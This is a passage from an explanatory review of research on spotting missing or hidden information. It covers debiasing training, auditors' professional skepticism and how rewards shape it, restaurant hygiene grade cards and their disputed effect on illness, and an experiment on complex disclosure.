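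The videos defined each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid it, such as looking for evidence against one's view or considering other explanations. The games put players in situations that provoked these biases. In the first game, they searched for a missing neighbour and made judgments from limited evidence. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

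Everyone took equivalent tests before the training, immediately after it, and online after eight weeks in the first experiment or twelve in the second. The table shows how far the overall bias scores fell from the first test, with effect sizes in brackets.

| Training | Immediately afterwards | Eight or twelve weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First game | 46% (1.68) | 35% (1.11) |
| First video | 19% (0.69) | 20% (0.66) |
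| Second game | 32% (1.74) | 24% (1.16) |
| Second video | 26% (1.75) | 19% (1.07) |

These effects are large by the usual standards of psychology. However, where Morewedge and colleagues report enough statistics to check, the effect size is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. It can therefore be large even when the average change is modest, if most people improve by a similar amount. The percentages are easier to interpret.

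Some effects also faded more than the averages over three biases show. The first game's effect size for confirmation bias, the error closest to neglecting missing evidence, fell from 1.09 to 0.58 in eight weeks. The second video had almost no lasting effect on people's tendency to assume that others think as they do (0.14 after twelve weeks).

The training transferred to some new problems. The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the tests, but bias on the other three also fell, with an effect size of 0.79 immediately afterward and 0.65 eight weeks later. However, all six were forms of one bias, which the game had named and explained. Noticing an unexplained gap in a company report is much further from what the game taught.

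Recognising a bias and avoiding it turned out to be partly separate skills. Immediately after training, people who had watched a video identified biases in examples better than those who had played a game. But in the first experiment, the game reduced people's own errors much more than the video did. The game's personal feedback and practice may explain this larger reduction, although the game also lasted twice as long and taught additional rules of logic and statistics.

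The main weakness is that neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test again or from guessing which answers the experimenters wanted. About a fifth of those who completed the training did not complete the later test. The comparison between game and video is more reliable, because Morewedge and colleagues assigned people at random. The game's overall advantage persisted after eight weeks in the first experiment, but after twelve weeks in the second it was small and only marginally significant.

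The tests also scored answers on a scale from unbiased to fully biased, so they may not show whether people had begun to err in the opposite direction, which matters if the goal is to teach calibrated skepticism.

Earlier research is mixed on whether expertise in one area carries over to others. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge, and philosophers with training in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. However, courses in statistics seem to make people use statistical reasoning more often in everyday problems. Those courses last far longer than an hour and give students many different examples of the same principle.

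### Redesigning the question about silence

For a website that controls what its visitors see, changing how it presents the problem looks more promising than training them. The site could ask, next to a missing rating, whether a doctor with four stars would have published the rating, then repeat the question for three, two and one. Visitors would have to consider each case, and could cross out the ratings that most doctors would publish. Sah and Read tried something similar, with mixed results, by asking people why a rating was missing, but they didn't take people through the possible ratings one by one.

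The table of totals at Harvard was ineffective, which suggests that laying out the cases may not be enough either. In the two-company problem, by contrast, people's pay depended on both cases at once, so they had to include the loss to work out what a high price would earn. A disclosure game could copy this by having receivers make one guess for a whole group of silent senders and paying the receivers for accuracy across the group.

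Any design like this needs someone who knows which cases are possible and roughly what senders do in each. A customer alone with a salesman has nobody to redesign the question, so only a habit of asking the redesigned question unprompted would help.

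## Raising the skepticism of financial auditors

Financial auditors are expected to ask what information is missing without being prompted. A company's managers prepare its accounts and usually gain when the accounts look good. An auditor from an outside firm then judges whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect investors' decisions. Much of the evidence comes from the managers, who decide which forecasts and explanations to offer. An auditor who checks only what they offer could confirm every figure and still miss an unrecorded debt.

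Auditors have training and a professional duty to notice missing information, but Nolder and Kadous (2018) note in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* that inspectors around the world often name a lack of skepticism as a root cause of deficient audits. Researchers have tried to raise auditors' skepticism by training them to think differently, putting them in a different frame of mind and changing what their superiors reward.

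### Neutral or doubtful

Auditing standards require professional skepticism, meaning a questioning attitude and a critical assessment of the evidence. The standards can be read as requiring either neutrality or presumptive doubt. A neutral auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and judges them on the evidence. An auditor who starts from presumptive doubt assumes that something may be wrong until the evidence shows otherwise.

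Suppose managers say they need to set aside less money for bad loans because their borrowers have become more reliable. A neutral auditor asks for payment records and accepts the change if the records support it. A doubtful auditor also wonders who selected those records, and asks for the records of loans left out of the sample.

Official guidance has elements of both readings. Under US professional standards, the Journal of Accountancy reports, talking to the client typically isn't enough to show that there is no material misstatement. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), went further in an older alert. According to Compliance Week, it told audit teams discussing how fraud might occur to set aside any belief that the managers are honest, which is not the same as believing that they lie.

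The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used in many countries, approved a tougher fraud standard in March 2025. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2025) adds requirements on skepticism and directs auditors to apply a "fraud lens" when they assess risks. It takes effect for financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Companies that report by calendar year will first be audited under it for their 2027 accounts, so inspectors can't yet say whether it helps.

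### Explaining an odd number

Auditors must carry out analytical procedures, in which they estimate what a figure should be from other information and then investigate any large difference. Junior auditors increasingly do this work, though they are worse at it than managers and partners. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) taught them to do it in two steps. Auditors first listed possible explanations for the unusual evidence (divergent thinking), then evaluated the list and struck out those that were not feasible (convergent thinking).

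Suppose a client's sales have risen by 20% while its shipping costs have stayed the same, and the client says it found a cheaper carrier. An auditor using the two steps would also write down that customers may have begun to collect their goods, that the company may have recorded sales before shipping anything, and that some of the sales may not exist. Without this list, the auditor would have only the client's explanation to consider. If the client did find a cheaper carrier, there would be a new contract and lower prices per parcel, which the auditor can check for.

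The experiment had three groups: one learned to list explanations and then strike some out, one learned only to list them, and one was a control group. Learning to list explanations increased the number and quality of the explanations auditors produced. Learning both steps improved them further, and made auditors more likely to think of the correct explanation and to choose it. No group learned only to strike out explanations, so the separate effect of that step is unclear, although auditors can't use it until they have listed some explanations.

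This exercise is close to the explicit procedure of listing and crossing out, which none of the disclosure experiments taught. Another advantage is that the experimenters scored auditors on finding the right answer, which takes more than distrusting the client. The exercise is less suited to omissions because it begins with unusual evidence, and a missing contract doesn't look unusual until somebody notices that it should be there.

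Auditors may also fail to think of the right explanation even when they know it. Marley tested two memory aids for retrieving relevant knowledge, and each helped auditors propose and select the cause of an unexpected fluctuation. Such studies are fairly rare. A review of skepticism research from 2013 to 2015, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), found few that considered training.

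### A frame of mind for complex estimates

Some figures in the accounts depend on the future, such as the value of an acquired business or the share of loans that borrowers won't repay. Auditors can check the arithmetic behind such an estimate and find no errors, even though another part of the audit file shows that the business has just lost its largest customer. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, studied the errors auditors make with these estimates and concluded that auditors need to think more broadly and combine information from more sources.

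Griffith and colleagues based their remedy on a psychological theory about decisions. People who are still considering whether to do something are in a deliberative mindset and tend to be open to arguments on both sides. Once they have decided, they move to an implemental mindset and concentrate on getting it done. An auditor with a deadline for completing a programme of tests is likely to be in an implemental mindset. The researchers used an intervention to put auditors in a deliberative mindset, and those auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates. A profile of Kadous, one of the four researchers, in Emory Business (2015) describes the intervention as a simple prompt that works unconsciously and makes auditors better at spotting inconsistencies.

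An exercise like this is cheap to run and reveals nothing about the client. The auditors also had to find the contradictory information themselves, whereas the hint in Enke's urn task told people exactly what they were overlooking.

IFAC summarises several other experiments from the same period in which auditors became more skeptical after thinking about their profession's norms and values, after a prompt that brought out their own interest in the work, or after reading a story with a metaphor about the deceit of people who supply information. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, auditors had to find evidence to support managers' valuation of an asset, to oppose it, or to do both. Those who had to do both offered a lower valuation. But Wolfe and colleagues found that auditors who thought intuitively were more skeptical than those who thought analytically, which counts against the idea that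 auditors lack deliberation.

The conflict may come from differences in how the experiments defined skepticism. An auditor has to judge that something is wrong and then act on that judgment, by asking for more evidence or telling a superior. A dissertation, *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks*, measured judgment and action separately. The deliberative mindset improved skeptical judgment, while the implemental mindset made skeptical action more likely. A prompt that helps auditors notice more problems could therefore make them slower to pursue those problems.

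### When justified suspicion finds nothing

Acting on a suspicion takes time and can annoy the client, and most suspicions turn out to be unfounded. In an experiment reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how knowing the outcome affects superiors' evaluations of skeptical staff. Superiors rated auditors well when they found a misstatement, but significantly lower when there turned out to be an innocent explanation, though the decision to investigate had been just as sensible. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that this happened even when the superior had followed and approved the investigation.

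Suppose, for example, that 5 out of every 100 red flags, or warning signs, lead to a misstatement. An auditor who investigates gains 10 points in the next evaluation for finding a misstatement and loses 2 for finding nothing. An auditor who accepts the client's explanation loses nothing if the accounts are right. If they are wrong, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody finds out later and the auditor loses 20 points, an average loss of 4.

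| The auditor's choice | Misstatement (5 in 100) | No misstatement (95 in 100) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | +10 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Accept the explanation | −4 | 0 | −0.2 |

The auditor does better by accepting the explanation. If *p* is the chance of a misstatement, investigating begins to pay when

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −4*p*

which gives *p* = 12.5%, or one in eight. Investors would draw the line elsewhere. If a missed misstatement costs them 100 and an investigation costs 2, they want auditors to follow up every red flag with more than a 2% chance of being real. The auditor in the example ignores everything between 2% and 12.5%, and no amount of training in spotting red flags would change that.

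The 5% figure is invented, but misstatements seem to be uncommon. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, cites an examination of 160 samples from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement, and 90% were wrong by half a percent of the balance or less. The auditors in the paper's own experiment had almost three years' experience on average, and 26% of them had never detected a material misstatement.

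A firm could also make its auditors too skeptical. With no penalty for a fruitless investigation, the auditor in the example would gain by pursuing every red flag, however weak. A penalty of about 0.3 points would make the auditor's threshold match the investors' 2%. In practice, a supervisor would do better to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

Researchers disagree about whether supervisors mark down auditors who investigate and find nothing. These auditors may get lower ratings than those who find a misstatement only because supervisors reward the finding. Testing for a penalty therefore requires comparing them with auditors who never investigated. In *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with practising auditors that separated the effects of investigating, finding something and exceeding the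 budget. Supervisors rewarded the auditors who found something and did not mark down the others, even for going over budget.

This disagreement matters because, in the example, an auditor who faces no penalty has no reason to ignore any red flag. On the other side, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the original study, again reported a penalty, and tried and failed to reduce it. Junior auditors also seem to expect a penalty. Even if they are wrong about their superiors, that expectation could keep them from investigating.

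### A bonus for looking

The obvious remedy is to reward auditors for reasonable investigations that find nothing, which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer call "costly skepticism". They tested this remedy on 112 audit seniors from one international firm, 110 of whom gave usable answers.

The seniors imagined that they were in their first year on the audit of a manufacturer called Madison. In the scenario, they had noticed changes earlier in the year in how long the company expected its equipment to last, and had done extra work to check them. This had irritated the client, exceeded the budget and found nothing. Half of the seniors read that their manager had rated the extra work "Exceeded Expectations", and the other half that it had "Met Expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward.

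They then examined the sales of Madison's sporting goods division, which had grown by 9%. Every financial figure fitted that growth. But the numbers of customers, employees and patents had all fallen, by 1%, 21% or 41% depending on the version (a minor, moderate or severe red flag). Participants read that more testing would probably exceed the budget again and that managers would resent unnecessary testing. They had to decide whether the sales figure needed more work.

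| Response | Not rewarded: minor flag | Not rewarded: severe flag | Rewarded: minor flag | Rewarded: severe flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for more work | 35% | 70% | about the same as severe | 44% |
| Would raise the red flag with the manager | 31% | 79% | 44% | 53% |

Auditors without the reward became more skeptical as the evidence got worse. Auditors with the reward responded to a 41% fall in customers much as they did to a 1% fall. They had noticed the difference, because their ratings of how badly the sales and the other figures disagreed also rose with the severity of the red flag. Unrewarded auditors who saw a larger inconsistency were more likely to ask for more work (a correlation of 0.37), but this was not true of the rewarded auditors (−0.06).

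Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer argue that auditors treat such a reward as luck. Auditors don't expect to be rewarded again, so they avoid risking a second fruitless investigation, an approach the researchers call "quit while you're ahead". Rewarded auditors did expect their manager to rate their next work lower than the auditors themselves thought it deserved.

The evidence that the reward reduced skepticism is weaker than the working paper's abstract suggests. Across all three levels of severity, the rewarded and unrewarded groups asked for more work about equally often. The largest gap, 70% without the reward against 44% with it, compares groups of roughly 18 people each, if the six groups were about equal in size. For that gap, the data are compatible with anything from a 57-point drop to a slight increase. The researchers' evidence of harm comes from a statistical model with an intermediate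 step. The reward raised auditors' estimates of how they would rank among their colleagues if they always got such an evaluation, and auditors with higher estimates investigated less. But asking for that estimate is close to asking what the evaluation was, and the estimates were not randomly assigned. The flat response to worsening evidence is the more convincing result.

NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes two experiments added in the published paper. In the second experiment, another 36 professional auditors reacted to the reward like those in the first, but 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to follow up on red flags. The students were not surprised to get a reward for careful work. In the third experiment, which involved 71 accounting students, those who learned that their supervisor consistently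 supported costly skepticism identified and investigated red flags more often.

Consistent support is therefore the most promising version of this remedy, but the experimental evidence for it comes from students, who had not yet learned to find such support surprising. The practising auditors who said their managers usually rewarded reasonable but fruitless investigations also reported more motivation to be skeptical. That is a correlation, and more motivated auditors may attract supportive managers.

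To learn which supervisors give such support, the same researchers asked 127 of them to evaluate a junior auditor whose red flag turned out to be innocent because the client had moved some operations overseas. Supervisors gave better ratings if they thought their own partner would approve, and if they had worked in teams where people consulted one another. Both findings appear in the working paper and the 2024 article. The article also reports better ratings from supervisors who tend to suspend judgment, but the working paper had found no effect of a skeptical personality. According to NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors*, the researchers examined 19 possible influences. With that many, one would on average appear significant by chance, so the two workplace findings deserve more trust than the one about personality.

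### Checklists for fraud

Audit firms have long used lists of warning signs for fraud, such as managers under pressure to meet a profit target. The lists are meant to stop auditors from forgetting a warning sign, and they give the firm a record that the auditors looked. Two older experiments suggest that using a list can also make auditors worse at recognising fraud.

In an experiment, Pincus (1989) gave auditors a case to assess, some with a questionnaire about red flags and some without. Those with the questionnaire considered a broader and more uniform set of warning signs, but when the case involved a real fraud, those without it assessed the risk better. Asare and Wright (2004) found that auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one, although the case gave reason for concern. Auditors who started from a standard programme of tests also designed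 less effective tests for the fraud.

A checklist can mislead auditors in two ways. They may treat it as a complete list of what matters, as Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' students did with a short description of a car, and so overlook a warning sign that isn't on it. Many reassuring answers can also outweigh the one that should have caused alarm, which would explain why Pincus's auditors considered more warning signs but judged fraud less likely. A checklist works better for confirming that someone took a known step than for finding a fraud designed to evade such steps.

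The two-step training and Marley's memory aids avoid some of this, because auditors have to come up with possible causes themselves. The instruction to look for evidence on both sides also does. But none of the three guarantees that two auditors will look at the same things, and a firm that has to defend its work in court may prefer the list.

Some international firms instead measure how skeptical their staff are by temperament, using a standard questionnaire, and urge those with low scores to be more skeptical. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, by Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, studies this practice. Because the advice is the same for every client and account, auditors who follow it will question all figures more, including sound ones.

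### Better detection or more suspicion

An auditor might review 100 estimates, ten of them unreasonable, and challenge five of the unreasonable ones and nine of the reasonable ones. After one kind of training, the auditor might challenge eight unreasonable estimates and still only nine reasonable ones. After another, the auditor might challenge eight unreasonable estimates and 36 reasonable ones. In an experiment that presents only an unreasonable estimate, both kinds of training would appear equally successful. In practice, the second would quadruple the number of fruitless challenges, and superiors who dislike fruitless work would soon stop them.

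Many of the results on auditors could reflect greater general suspicion rather than a better ability to spot problems. The auditors who looked for evidence on both sides gave a lower valuation, but that is only better if the managers' figure was too high. The story about deceit made auditors more skeptical of people who supply information, and presumably would have done so even if the managers were honest. Griffith and colleagues have a stronger case, because a generally suspicious auditor would also reject an unreasonable estimate but would not necessarily get better at spotting the inconsistencies that make it unreasonable.

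The most informative studies vary the evidence or ask for a specific answer. Plumlee and colleagues scored auditors on whether they reached the correct explanation. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer varied the severity of the red flag to see whether skepticism rose with it. If they had used only the minor red flag, the rewarded auditors would have looked at least as ready as the others to alert their manager, and the researchers would have missed the harm the rewards did. The working paper adopts earlier researchers' view that the right amount of skepticism depends on the assessed risk, which is what calibrated skepticism means for an auditor.

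Auditors can also distrust the wrong source. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla, 2022) reports an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted managers' estimate. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Because they trusted the AI less, they ended up closer to the figure preferred by the managers, who had an interest in it. Auditors have since become more used to AI and may now trust it too much. In one set of interviews that IFAC describes, audit partners worried that technology would keep junior staff from learning to think critically and probe for answers. More automated analysis will probably also produce more red flags with innocent explanations, and so more of the work for which auditors expect no thanks.

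### From case materials to inspection results

In most of these experiments, an auditor spends about half an hour on a case about an imaginary company. Real auditors have to act on their doubts in front of the client. When Bennett and Hatfield had junior auditors deal with an actor playing a manager, the auditors collected less evidence if the manager was intimidating, to avoid another meeting. Real auditors are also tired. Schaefer and Brazel cite a survey in which auditors said their workload often exceeded the point where quality starts to suffer, and 40% thought it began to impair their judgment. A prompt that works in a training session may do little in the last week before a deadline.

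Inspection results don't show an obvious improvement. In 2022, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission found too little audit evidence in 32% of the key areas it reviewed at the country's six largest firms. In 2025, a decade after Griffith and colleagues published their remedy, the PCAOB was still criticising auditors in its inspection reports for not sufficiently assessing the evidence behind managers' estimates. But these findings are weak evidence about whether the remedy works, since few auditors may have used it.

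Inspectors also judge from the audit file whether the work was sufficient, not whether it detected misstatements. An audit can fail inspection even when the accounts are correct, and a firm could improve its results by documenting more. In a survey by Westermann and colleagues, auditors said that inspections and reviews of their files made them more skeptical, but that excessive documentation made them less so.

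IFAC's review proposes a better test, in which some real audits include a prompt and others don't. If 5% of audits contain a material misstatement, and a prompt raises the share auditors catch from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 misstated accounts in each group, or around 3,700 audits in all, to detect the difference reliably. They would also have to find out about the misstatements that auditors in either group missed, which might take years to come to light, if they ever did.

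## Compulsory grades and labels for consumers

Noticing what managers leave out is part of an auditor's job. Shoppers and diners have less training and less time, so lawmakers have often required every seller to publish the same facts. When restaurants must post their grades, for example, a diner can see a C in the window instead of having to work out what a missing grade means. Whether such a law leaves people better informed depends on whether they use the facts and how much freedom sellers keep in presenting them.

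### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing hygiene grade cards. After each inspection, a restaurant received an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. The card showed the numerical score if it was below 70. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results.

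Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make display compulsory. Until a city did so, its restaurants received the same cards but could choose not to display them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared compulsory and voluntary display using inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They also compared hospital admissions across California. The table shows the changes they attributed to the cards.

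| Outcome | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | not clearly different from an A |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | −20% | −13% |

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The average restaurant took in roughly $260,000 a year, so an A added almost $15,000.

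Scores rose nearly as much under voluntary display as under compulsory display. But almost all the cities made display compulsory within a year, and Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for it, so the rise may not show that a standard card is enough to start the unraveling. The revenue figures give less support to voluntary display, because where owners had a choice, restaurants with a B, a C or no grade did about as well as those with an A.

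One possible reason is that diners assumed a restaurant without a grade card in its window hadn't been inspected yet. This was a sensible guess in the first quarter of 1998, when about 85% of restaurants had no card to show. By the fourth quarter only 4% had no card to show, so a missing card deserved much more suspicion, but diners would have had to follow the progress of the inspections to know this.

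Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Once the cards existed, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small fault when a restaurant was a point short of an A. Jin and Leslie therefore looked separately at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, which an inspector can't easily ignore because the next inspector would find them too. Points deducted for these faults fell by 19%, which is better evidence of real improvement.

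### The fall in illness

The drop in hospital admissions made the Los Angeles cards famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that the illness finding came up in 61% of the debates the researchers could identify. They had planned to use hospital admissions to evaluate a grading scheme in Seattle, but found that the numbers fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% fall. This made them wonder why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

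The original data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to 1983–2009 and added reported cases of illness. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grade cards were introduced. Its main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling when the cards were introduced, including in places that didn't adopt them. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

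They then applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The estimated effect was about the same size there, even though those counties never had the policy, so the model can't be used to show that the cards worked.

The model also had a flaw of its own. It was meant to compare changes in food-related admissions with changes in other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and elsewhere. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, food-related admissions changed by −0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The estimated effect of the cards should therefore be

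(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

or practically nothing. But the original model allowed the two kinds of illness to follow separate trends only in Los Angeles. Elsewhere it gave them a single shared trend, which for the rest of Southern California was −0.05 and fitted neither. With the model's own slightly different figures for Los Angeles, the calculation becomes

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29

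which looks like a fall of about a quarter.

The flaw mattered less in the original comparison with all of California. Correcting it reduced the estimate for compulsory display from −0.31 to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. When Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another common food-borne infection, the earlier trends in Los Angeles and the rest of the state became more alike, and the estimate was no longer significant.

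In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the benefit would have had to reach ten counties almost at once, when inspectors needed months to issue cards even within Los Angeles, and because the decline had begun in 1994. They also quote Jin and Leslie as conceding that the corrected model's results are "more trustworthy".

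The outbreak is the better explanation, so the 20% fall in illness should not count as an effect of the cards. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the revenue result still shows that customers responded to the grades. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now weaker and rests mainly on the drop in building faults, because inspectors influenced the scores and the illness data no longer support that conclusion.

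### An empty door in England and in Wales

Food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland receive a hygiene rating from 0 to 5. Displaying the rating became compulsory in Wales in November 2013 and in Northern Ireland in October 2016, but in England the Food Standards Agency can only encourage businesses to display it.

English food businesses mostly behave as the theory of selective disclosure predicts. *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (Food Safety News, 2020) reports that almost three quarters of businesses with a hygiene rating of 5 displayed it, compared with 45% of those with a 4, 31% with a 3 and a quarter with anything lower. When the Food Standards Agency asked businesses in 2015 why they didn't display their rating, the most common reason was that it was low (25%), followed by head office policy (15%).

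Even so, an empty door in England is weaker evidence of a dirty kitchen than it may seem. Suppose that English ratings are distributed like those in Wales, where Food Safety Magazine's *Mandatory food hygiene rating display has driven drastic improvement among Welsh businesses* reports that 71% of businesses have a 5 and 96% have at least a 3. Suppose also that 40% of businesses with a 3 or a 4 display it. Out of every 100 businesses, the number that display nothing is then

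71 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.75 ≈ 18 + 15 + 3 = 36

Half of the 36 businesses without a sticker have a perfect rating, and only three have a rating below 3. A missing sticker would double the chance of a very poor rating, from 4% to about 8%. That is a real but modest warning, and a customer who avoided every business without a sticker would mostly be avoiding clean ones. Where stickers are compulsory, customers can read the rating instead of guessing it from a missing sticker.

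The law does lead more businesses to display their hygiene ratings. IFST's *Display of food hygiene ratings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* reports that the share of businesses in Northern Ireland with a rating visible from outside rose from 48% in 2016 to 82% in a later audit. In 2021, the Food Standards Agency found ratings on display at 85% of businesses in Wales, 84% in Northern Ireland and 64% in England. By 2025, its latest audit put the figures at 93%, 92% and 70%. About 5% of the stickers on display in each country didn't match the official database.

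These comparisons probably understate the law's effect, because some English owners told the Food Standards Agency that they thought display was already compulsory. In a survey done before the Welsh law, 41% of businesses that weren't displaying their rating said they would if it were better, and 16% said they would if the law required it (FoodBev, *Wales is failing to display food hygiene*). The missing ratings that matter most to customers are those of owners waiting for a better one, and voluntary schemes don't get these owners to display them.

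It is less clear whether the law also made Welsh kitchens cleaner. Food Safety Magazine credits compulsory display with the large rise in top ratings since 2013, but this comparison over time has no control group. Businesses in England also receive inspections and ratings, so a fair test would compare how quickly ratings improved in the two countries from similar starting points.

### Hiding a number in a sum

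A restaurant that must display its grade as a letter on a card has little control over how the information is presented. Many disclosure laws are looser, and a company can comply by publishing the required facts in a form that few people will understand. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, mention General Electric's 2014 annual report, which was 257 pages long. A complicated business may need a long report, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has made one longer than necessary.

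Their laboratory experiment ruled out the innocent explanation. In each round, the computer gave a sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender could not hide the number or lie about it, but could choose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. The computer then filled the report with that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 2 could show the receiver a single 2 or a table of 20 numbers that added up to 2.

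Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the number, without paper or a calculator. If they ran out of time, the computer entered a random guess. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, as in the earlier Harvard game with blank messages. In the main experiment, 294 participants played 30 rounds, switching roles at random. After every round, they learned the secret number, the report length and the guess.

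The unraveling argument applies here too, with complexity in place of silence. In theory, every sender with more than a 1 should keep the report short.

In practice, senders used five or fewer numbers in only 43% of rounds, and they mostly made the bad news complicated. The table shows how often they chose at least 15 numbers and how receivers' guesses compared with the truth across all reports.

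| Secret number | Share of reports with 15 or more numbers | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.6 |

Many receivers added correctly, and the median guess was right for every secret number. The errors still benefited senders with bad news. When reports were of the maximum length, the secret number averaged 3.5, but receivers guessed 4.1 on average. Some of this gap arose because guesses could not go below 1, so any wrong guess about a 1 was too high. The random guesses after a timeout also raised the average, but receivers who answered in time still guessed almost half a point too high on the longest reports.

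Longer reports led to much larger errors even when the secret number was the same. When it was 2, receivers' guesses were off by 0.2 on average if the report had up to five numbers, and by 1.2 if it had at least 15. A rule requiring short reports would have protected receivers much better than the actual rule, which required only that reports be true.

### Suspicious of the sender, but not of the sum

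Most receivers knew that long reports were a bad sign. After the last round, participants estimated the average secret number behind reports with 16 to 20 numbers. Their mean answer was 2.5, below the true average of 3.6. Yet when they saw such reports during the rounds, they had guessed 4.2 on average. By the experimenters' measure, only 12.6% of participants were naive about why senders used complexity.

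Overconfidence in arithmetic seems to have been a bigger problem than naivety. In a test with four sums of 20 numbers, about a third of the 160 people thought they had solved more than they had. The more people overrated themselves, the more they overestimated the number in complex reports. A statistical model that included this overconfidence predicted guesses much better than one that included only naivety.

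An example shows why confidence matters. In the experiment, just over 5% of reports with at least 15 numbers hid a 7, because senders with a 7 usually kept their reports short. Suppose a receiver adds correctly 72.5% of the time, which was the estimated accuracy in the test, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine numbers. If the sum comes to 7, the chance that the secret number really is a 7 is

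(0.053 × 0.725) / (0.053 × 0.725 + 0.947 × 0.275/9) = 57%

For a sum of 2, the same calculation gives about 85%. A receiver should therefore doubt a high sum much more than a low one, and allow that the actual number may be lower. Someone who feels sure of the sum sees no reason to do this, even after correctly concluding that the sender was probably hiding something.

Feedback helped less than it had with blank messages. In the longest category of reports, the average error fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders with a 10 also learned to shorten their reports, from an average of 5.8 numbers to 2.5, while those with a 1 learned to lengthen theirs, from 14.5 to 16. Errors were similar in size in a smaller set of sessions without feedback, which had 66 participants.

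Receivers have different things to learn in the two games. A blank message always looks the same, so after a few corrections a receiver can settle on guessing 1.5. Each long report contains a new sum, and someone who learns that the answer was 3 instead of 6 may just decide to add more carefully. Jin and colleagues also gave 70 people further sums after telling them how often each answer occurred. The participants' errors on the lowest numbers were somewhat smaller than in the game, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and the test was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

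### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Results like these support the view of the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who call mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" and list many disclosures that ordinary people struggle to understand. A law can force a lender to state its terms, but the borrower still has to find the important ones, understand them and compare them with another lender's. Even people with a strong reason to do this often fail. Jin and colleagues describe a study of 23,894 employees at one American company who chose among health plans that differed only in their premiums and in how much of the costs employees paid themselves. Most chose a plan that was worse than another available to them, and the excess spending came to 24% of their premiums.

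Defenders of disclosure reply that a grade on a door has little in common with a page of small print. Fung, Graham and Weil, who studied many disclosure policies, argue for "targeted transparency", which means giving people simple facts when they are about to decide. According to Ho and colleagues, even the critics Ben-Shahar and Schneider at one point called the Los Angeles cards an effective "emblem of simplification", although they doubted the fall in illness.

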